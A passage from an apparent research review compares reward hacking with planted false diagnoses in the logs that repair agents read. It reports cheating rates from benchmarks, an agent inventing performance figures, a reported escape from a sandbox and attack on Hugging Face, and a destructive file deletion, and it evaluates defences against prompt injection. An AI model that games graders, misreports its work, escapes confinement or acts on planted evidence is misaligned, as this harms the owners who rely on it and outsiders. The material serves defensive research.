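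Everitt and colleagues treat the boat race and the broken reward sensor as the same problem because the observed reward is wrong in both. But the two need different fixes. The boat game counted points correctly, so OpenAI needed to reward something else. The cleaning robot's owner needs to repair a sensor.

The cases also differ in whether anyone caused the fault on purpose, which gives four combinations:

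| | By accident | Planted by someone |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the objective | A boat circles for points instead of racing | A rival puts extra targets in the lagoon, and hitting them earns real points |
| Fault in the evidence | A broken gauge shows a full disk, so the repair agent deletes files | A false log line leads the repair agent to install an insecure program |

Enron's maintenance schedules belong with the rival's targets, and the cancelled orders belong with the log line.

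The boat race and the log line differ both in intent, as Pasquini and colleagues stress, and in what is at fault. An attack with the rival's targets would differ from the boat race only in intent, so the name would fit it better.

The table doesn't cover every failure. The robot runner that couldn't get past an opponent lying on the ground had a sound objective and accurate observations, but its policy responded badly to those observations.

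### Would the agent act if it knew who wrote the data?

You can usually tell the rows apart by asking whether the agent would still act if it knew who wrote the data and why. If it would, the fault is in the objective; otherwise, it is in the evidence.

The boat would still circle if it knew that a rival had placed the targets, because hitting them would still earn points. The repair agent would stop deleting files if it knew that the gauge was broken. In the shop example, an agent that knows a stranger wrote the line goes back to giving a 5% probability that an outdated component is to blame, so it restarts the program instead of installing the package.

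The answer depends on the agent's objective as well as the data. In that example, a full fix scored 10. If the owner had set that score at 60, installing the package would have an expected score of 0.05 × 60 − 0.95 = 2.05, slightly more than the 2 for restarting. The agent would then install the package even if it knew where the advice came from. Its objective would be at fault, because it values a full fix so highly and ignores the possibility of a break-in.

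The cleaning robot could also belong in either row, depending on its goal. After someone explains the short circuit, it will stay in the shower if its goal is the highest possible reading, but get out and go back to work if its goal is a clean house.

The question is harder to use as an experiment, because a language model may identify a claim's source and still rely on the claim, as Liao and colleagues found. A model that acts on a claim labelled untrusted may have a bad objective, but it may also be poor at using the label, or tend to run any command it reads, as Llama seemed to when it followed harmless logs. Stopping when it is told the source is therefore better evidence that an agent had a false belief than continuing is that it has a bad objective.

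### Is "reward hacking" the right name?

The main argument for the name is that the agent accepts an easy solution that seems to complete its task. Override injections failed against the same agent when they were placed in the log the same way, which suggests that the attack depends on the agent still trying to complete its task. The name also serves as a warning to owners that an agent can ignore every hostile command and still do what an attacker wants.

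Researchers already use the term "reward hacking" for models that receive no reward, which answers the objection that a deployed language model usually receives none. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested already-trained models on tasks with an automatic grader and called it reward hacking when they cheated, even though the grader gave them no reward during the test.

A better objection is that the agent may simply hold a false belief. Thaman uses "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and "specification gaming" for the wider problem. In one of Thaman's examples, a DeepSeek model had to train and evaluate a small prediction program. It read the code that would check its submission, saw that the code never opened the program, and handed in an empty file with invented performance figures. The model must have known that it hadn't measured anything, whereas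 the shop's agent thought it had found the fault.

The agent may not even satisfy its proxy, since an insecure program doesn't stop requests from failing. But if the attacker caused the alert, they can stop sending bad requests after the repair. The alert will then end, and the false diagnosis will seem correct.

Under a broad definition, the attack is also a kind of indirect prompt injection, and that term describes it well for language-model agents. But it can lead defenders to look for hidden commands, just as "reward hacking" can lead them to look for a badly written objective. Defenders looking for either would find little wrong at the shop, where the problem was a false statement that the agent had no good reason to believe. "Input spoofing" is probably the most accurate existing term, although it doesn't convey that the attacker designs the false evidence around the agent's objective.

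### How often agents cheat without an attacker

Thaman's benchmark gave 13 models realistic jobs such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or supervision. In one log search, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. This took two steps, while the honest solution would have taken about eight.

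These are the cheating rates for six of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models had higher rates on the harder versions, though the increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance. The zeros are also less certain than Thaman's upper limit of 1.3% suggests, because that limit was calculated as if the steps of a job were independent trials.

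Training seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 cheated in only 0.6% of cases. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, whereas R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

Thaman also reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by hiding files the agents didn't need, protecting the grader and checking each step. Task completion fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader makes sense when agents exploit how their work is measured, but it wouldn't help an agent misled by a false log entry.

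More recent models still vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that launched in December 2026, measures agents' average rate of cheating on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

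Small differences between these scores mean little. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan seems to define cheating broadly. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Deleting the file met the request but didn't exploit a grader.

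The measured rate of cheating can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits of such challenges found 0.3% and 3.4%. Some of the gap may come from how auditors detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a language model to look for actions that go outside the task's scope or break its rules, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

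Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. Those models can't have thought the user wanted them to look up the answer. The extra information did little to stop them, as one would expect when the fault isn't in the evidence.

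This kind of cheating can also harm outsiders. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer, and no attacker had planted anything for them to find.

### Are agents that cheat more also easier to steer?

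We might expect the two faults to be linked, because an agent in a hurry to finish might both take a real shortcut and accept a false diagnosis without checking it. But an honest agent could still be gullible, because a deceived agent, unlike most cheating agents, doesn't know that it is avoiding the work.

GPT-4o looks like such an agent. It cheated in only 0.9% of Thaman's standard tasks, but recommended the attacker's repair in 96% of the trials on repair agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated about five times as often as GPT-4o, yet the two ran planted commands at nearly the same rate in LogJack (53.8% and 52.5%). The tests used different tasks, and two models can't establish a pattern, but the results show that a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist planted evidence.

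Gray Swan tests models for both weaknesses, and Faisal says its ranking "flips" for indirect prompt injection. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to injection, although the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. This is evidence against a simple link between the two weaknesses. It is only indirect evidence about false diagnoses, because a model that resists planted commands may still act on planted explanations.

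A direct test would use pairs of models that share a base but differ in how often they cheat, as the two DeepSeek models do. Each model would handle the same simulated faults in four versions:

- a real shortcut that stops the alert without repairing anything
- a false log line that recommends a harmful repair
- the same false line with a reliable notice that a stranger wrote it
- a harmless log line of similar length

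The harmless version would show how often each model proposes a harmful repair anyway. If the model that cheats more also follows the false line more often after adjusting for that baseline rate, the two weaknesses probably share a cause. The notice would show whether a model follows the line because it trusts the source. The experimenters would need about 80 different faults per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%.

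Training that reduces cheating might also make agents harder to deceive if the two weaknesses share a cause. Otherwise, a developer could eliminate cheating and still have an agent that installs a stranger's program.

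## Which defences work, and at what cost?

For agents that read logs, the defence with the best results removes text written by strangers before the agent sees it. In the experiments on repair agents, this stopped every attack and barely affected the agent's ordinary work. Agents that need such text to do their job can't use this defence. The other defences either miss convincing false advice or stop the agent from finishing many of its tasks.

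### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks text for signs of an attack before the agent acts on it. Pasquini and colleagues tried three with their repair agents: Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, and DataSentinel, a research model trained against simulated attackers. Each detector checked every line the agent received. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel flagged 15%.

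None of the three flagged a clean line, so DataSentinel could still be useful as an alarm. The owner would know from a single flagged line that someone is planting text, even if the detector missed the rest.

Shah got similar results with commercial filters on LogJack. Azure's filter caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught 1 and also flagged a harmless item. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the data that an agent's tools return, so it never checked the logs. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that its reward programme for security flaws didn't cover ways around its AI safety filters.

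A classifier learns from examples of attacks and clean text. If most of the attacks are open commands to a language model, it learns to recognise such commands. A planted repair describes a fault and recommends a fix, as genuine manuals and incident reports do, so the classifier treats it as clean. Koetzle and Pasquini say the detectors miss the planted texts because these are too different from the attacks in their training data, not because the detectors are broken.

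Adding planted repair advice to the classifier's training examples might help, but true and false advice can read the same, and the classifier can't inspect the server to check which is true.

Shah's results point to another cause. The filters recognised the same attacks when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text, so that text must affect the verdict. A defender could try splitting each entry into fields and checking each field separately. But a defender who can do that can also remove the fields that strangers fill in, leaving no attacks to detect.

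### Removing strangers' text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, removes those fields. The owner sets it up before the agent starts work:

1. A program lists the public parts of the website, and the owner adds any that it missed.
2. The program sends requests to all of them, with a unique marker in each place where a visitor can enter text.
3. It searches the logs, measurements and request traces for the marker. Strangers can write in any field where the marker turns up.
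4. A language model writes a template for each affected type of log entry. The template splits the entry into named parts, such as the time, the error code and the username, and marks the part that held the marker as untrusted. For records in a strict format, ordinary code does most of this.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares everything the agent reads with the templates and replaces each untrusted part with a neutral label, such as "username 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused fifty errors. The original entry stays in the log for human engineers. At the shop, the agent would see that a request had failed, when, and with what error code, but a numbered label would replace the stranger's diagnosis.

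Setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and every one failed because the planted text never reached the agent.

That test favours the defence, because AIOpsShield looks for vulnerable fields with the same software that the attack uses to reach them. If the software misses a field, the attack will probably miss it too, but a human attacker might find it. The owner has an advantage in finding such fields, because they can read the program's source code and an outsider usually can't. Templates can also fail on text they weren't designed for. The researchers tested theirs with random characters and recommend that a person check them. An owner would presumably have to repeat the setup whenever an update changes what the program records.

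On the 12 ordinary repair tasks, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The tasks were a lenient test, though, because all 12 involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depended on anything visitors typed. Some real faults do depend on what visitors type, for example when an unusual character in a name crashes the payment program. An agent that sees only "username 12" couldn't find that cause, and an engineer would have to read the original entry.

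AIOpsShield also does not change which events get recorded. If a stranger fails to log in a thousand times, the logs will still contain a thousand accurate records, which might be enough to make a security agent block someone. AIOpsShield also can't stop an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools or with some other source of its data.

### When the agent needs the text

AIOpsShield works because an agent repairing a server rarely needs to read what visitors wrote. Web agents often need such text to do their task. For example, an agent can't use guest reviews to choose a hotel if each one has been replaced with a placeholder such as "review 1".

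A more selective defence would remove the instructions and keep the information. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that work through the command line. In each of 89 tasks, they moved a necessary detail from the user's request to a file or other output that the agent was likely to read. They put a harmless, unrelated instruction beside it. A good agent would use the detail and ignore the instruction.

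SIC, one of six defences tested against prompt injection, rewrites what the agent reads to remove instructions. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the share of runs in which the agent followed an irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%. It also cut the share of tasks completed from 36% to 1%, because it removed useful detail along with the instructions.

A coding agent may need the exact error message to repair a crash, yet in Tenet's attacks the attacker wrote the false fix in the error report. The agent's owner could hide the parts of the report that the agent never needs, but would still need another defence for the rest.

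### Training the model

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Meta SecAlign does this and is widely regarded as the state of the art, according to *LongPIBench* (2026).

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests Meta SecAlign and six other defences against attackers who used fixed texts and attackers who revised their text after seeing how the agent responded. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Meta SecAlign was among the defences that did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on those defences succeeded up to 50% of the time.

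He and colleagues trained two models to check, before each step, whether the step follows from the user's task. The training examples came from a simulated attacker, which earned extra reward for finding new kinds of attack, so that the models would learn to resist more than one. Six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against the other. Each attack had 40 cases, so these rates correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs per model.

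Large commercial models resist many injections without added defences. In *Trident*, a November 2026 paper on agents whose plans depend on what they read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. But most AgentDojo tasks don't require the agent to choose its next step based on the text that carries the attack. Attacks on the same model succeeded 12.9% of the time on ReplanInject, a new benchmark where nearly every task does require this. So training seems to work best against text that, unlike a planted repair, has little to do with the agent's job.

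Mavali and colleagues found the same weakness. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted the irrelevant instruction 88% of the time when the instruction contained nothing specific to the task, but only 50% of the time when it closely resembled part of the task. Resistance also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 27%, although the two were about equally good at the original tasks.

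*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the harm depends on how much authority the user granted, which the model's inputs don't contain. This goes a little too far, since an owner can state the agent's permissions in its instructions. Training still has a similar limit in the shop example. It can make a model more likely to check a stranger's claim, but it can't show whether this server has an outdated component.

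### Checking whether an action serves the task

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed checking whether each instruction serves the user's task, rather than whether it looks harmful. Their defence uses a language model to list the user's goals and every later instruction, including the agent's own planned actions and any instructions in the data the agent reads. It then scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1. If an instruction's total score is zero, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the goals. It also blocks any action that fails the check.

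On AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.1%, because the attacks rarely diverted it. An ordinary detector cut attack success to 8.0% in the same test, but the agent then completed only 21.1% of its tasks.

Task Shield would probably do little for the shop. The owner asked the agent to fix the fault, and installing the recommended package looks like a step towards fixing it. If the checker also treats the log entry as true, it will approve the installation. Task Shield also deliberately gives a medium score to reasonable attempts at the task, even ones that might not work, because a stricter rule would block the exploratory steps that agents need to take.

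Jia and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list and the agent has to take instructions from the data because the list defines the task. They don't test false diagnoses, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to their defence, Task Shield, might get past it.

How well the check works also depends on the model that performs it. When Mavali and colleagues ran Task Shield with GPT-5.4 mini, the agent followed the irrelevant instruction in only 7% of runs and completed 33% of tasks, close to its usual 36%. With MiniMax-M2.7 or a Qwen model, Task Shield didn't both keep the agent from following the instruction and keep task completion near its usual level.

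### Planning before reading

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. According to *Trident*, one model writes a program from the user's request before it reads any data. A second model, which can't take actions, extracts details from the untrusted text when the program needs them. Fixed rules then block any action that depends on untrusted data in a forbidden way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes from Monday's meeting to a colleague. The agent first writes a program that finds the notes, looks up the colleague's address and sends the email. Text that a stranger has put in the notes can't add a step, because the agent finished the program before opening them.

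No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the tests for *Trident*, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With GPT-4.1, it completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, compared with 82.5% for an agent with no defence. On ReplanInject it completed 7.4%, compared with about 86%. In 574 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs, the rules blocked an action unrelated to the attacker only because the action depended on untrusted data.

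A repair agent can't write its plan before reading the telemetry either, because it needs the telemetry to find out what is broken. Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour would suit such open-ended work.

The defence that *Trident* introduces, also called Trident, lets untrusted data influence the plan, but only through narrow questions. The planning model never reads the raw text. It asks another model questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, and the software counts how much information each answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. If β is the limit on information from answers and σ the limit on information from events such as failed requests, then:

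> number of courses of action the attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β+σ)

With a total of 10 bits, for example, the attacker can choose among at most 1,024 courses of action. In practice the limit would have to be much higher, because a typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for events, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allows nearly 17 million possibilities, so the formula alone rules out very little.

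A single bit could be enough to cause harm at the shop. If the planning model checks whether an outdated component caused the failures, the stranger's log line can produce a false "yes". *Trident* acknowledges that its defence doesn't judge whether content is true, and that one bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit that action.

The defence therefore depends largely on the rules. An administrator writes them before the agent starts, and untrusted text can't change them. The shop's owner could let the agent install only current programs from an approved list. The stranger might then cause an unnecessary update, but couldn't choose an insecure program.

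With these rules and a user who approved every request, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack. It did worst on tasks where the choice of actions depended on the text, completing 22% to 41% of them. With GPT-4.1, each run cost about 10 cents, roughly eight times as much as without a defence.

### Limiting what the agent can do

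An owner can also assume that the agent will sometimes be deceived, and limit the damage it can do. Shah points out that an agent with read-only tools can't run an attacker's code or change anyone's access rights, whatever the log contains. It can still report a false diagnosis to someone who can do those things.

Telling an agent not to make changes is a weaker defence than removing its tools. In LogJack, an instruction not to apply fixes cut the rate at which most models ran planted commands to about 0%, but it cut Llama 3.3 70B's rate only to 30%. Llama also tried to run the attacker's code in 7 of 30 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 1 of 30. Neither model could have done so without a tool for running commands.

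Many owners seem to rely on instructions to secure their agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of the rule files that developers write for their agents. The study found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software, so they worked only if the agent followed them.

For agents that need to make changes, Shah suggests sorting commands by risk. The software would allow read-only commands automatically, require a person's approval for ordinary changes, and block general-purpose shell commands and changes to access rights. Shah expects this to prevent most of LogJack's attacks but didn't test it.

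*Trident* provides some evidence that simple rules can work. With a generic set of rules that allowed all reading and restricted every change, the agent completed 52.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 54.2% under the original handwritten rules. With every request approved, attack success rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. The generic version kept Trident's other protections, so its rules wouldn't necessarily do as well alone.

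Command rules would help against some of the harmful repairs in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues. A rule against adding new software sources would block the most dangerous repair. A rule against installing older versions would block the harmful downgrades, but it would also block legitimate ones, which are a standard remedy after a bad update. Changing a health check to an unencrypted connection looks like any other settings change, so the owner would have to anticipate that risk to write a rule against it.

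### Human approval

User approval works well if the user can see what is wrong. In the tests of Trident, a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action would have stopped every attack on ReplanInject. Even a user who wrongly approved one in ten of those requests would have let through at most 0.6% of attacks.

Those estimates assume that the danger is visible, as when a request names the attacker's bank account. But an engineer at the shop would see a proposal to install a particular program and a diagnosis that fits the alert. Agents often add true details that make such a report more convincing, so an engineer who only reads it adds little independent evidence.

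Repeated harmless approval requests could make this worse, because users may stop reading the requests closely. Trident asked for about one approval per run on ReplanInject, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action. The study used simulated users, so it can't show how often real users would stop reading closely.

A better request would show where the evidence came from. Trident quotes untrusted content in its requests and labels it as untrusted. An engineer who learned that the diagnosis rested on one line from an anonymous visitor would have a good reason to test for the fault first. Testing takes time, which the owner hoped to save by using an agent, but the owner could require it only for repairs that are dangerous or hard to undo.

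### Assistants that read security logs

Two studies from 2026 combined several simple defences on language models that help security staff read logs. Most of the attacks tried to hide a real intrusion, roughly the reverse of provoking a security agent with false alarms.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini on three jobs: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They used four styles of planted text. Open commands and text that resembled encoded data hardly ever worked, even without a defence. False claims of authority and imitations of the log's own structure often did. The last column here averages their published results for those two styles:

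| Defence | Attack success, all four styles | Attack success, the two effective styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Marking fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marking, and filtering suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Marking, and allowing only fixed answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Limiting the assistant to a few fixed answers worked no better than the phrase filter against the attacks that matter, although Pandey and Bhujang call it their strongest defence. The assistant can still pick the wrong answer. When it labelled entries, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with marked fields alone and 33% of the time with both marked fields and fixed answers.

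Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Without a defence, text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96% of them, usually by getting the assistant to omit or downplay the attack. A monitor that checked only for an explicit "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of which contained attacks. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, which left 8.4%. An attacker who can keep sending web requests may still succeed at that rate.

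### The defences compared

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Many open commands to the model | Nearly all planted repairs in logs | Little in the log tests, but many unfinished tasks on AgentDojo |
| Replacing strangers' text (AIOpsShield) | Every attack in the repair-agent experiments | Fields that setup overlooks, and misleading events | Setup for each application, and details that visitors typed |
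| Training the model | Most text unrelated to the task | Some text that fits the task, and some adaptive attacks | Further training |
| Task Shield | Actions that don't serve the user's task | Harmful actions that seem to serve it | Extra model calls throughout the task |
| CaMeL | Text that tries to change the plan | False information in places the rules allow | Nearly all tasks whose plan depends on the data |
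| Trident | Over 95% of attacks on ReplanInject, even with every request approved | False answers that lead to permitted actions | About eight times the price with GPT-4.1, and some unfinished tasks |
| Read-only tools | Direct changes to the system | False diagnoses that reach a person | Automatic repair |
| An instruction not to apply fixes | Nearly all planted commands in seven of LogJack's eight models | 30% of them in Llama, and false diagnoses in reports | Automatic repair |
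| Rules on risky commands | Dangerous actions the owner anticipated | Harmful changes that look routine | Delays to some genuine repairs |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong to the reviewer | Convincing false diagnoses | Staff time and slower repairs |
| Combined defences for security logs | About 90% of successful attacks in one study | The remaining attacks, which a persistent attacker may find | Extra checks on the input and output |
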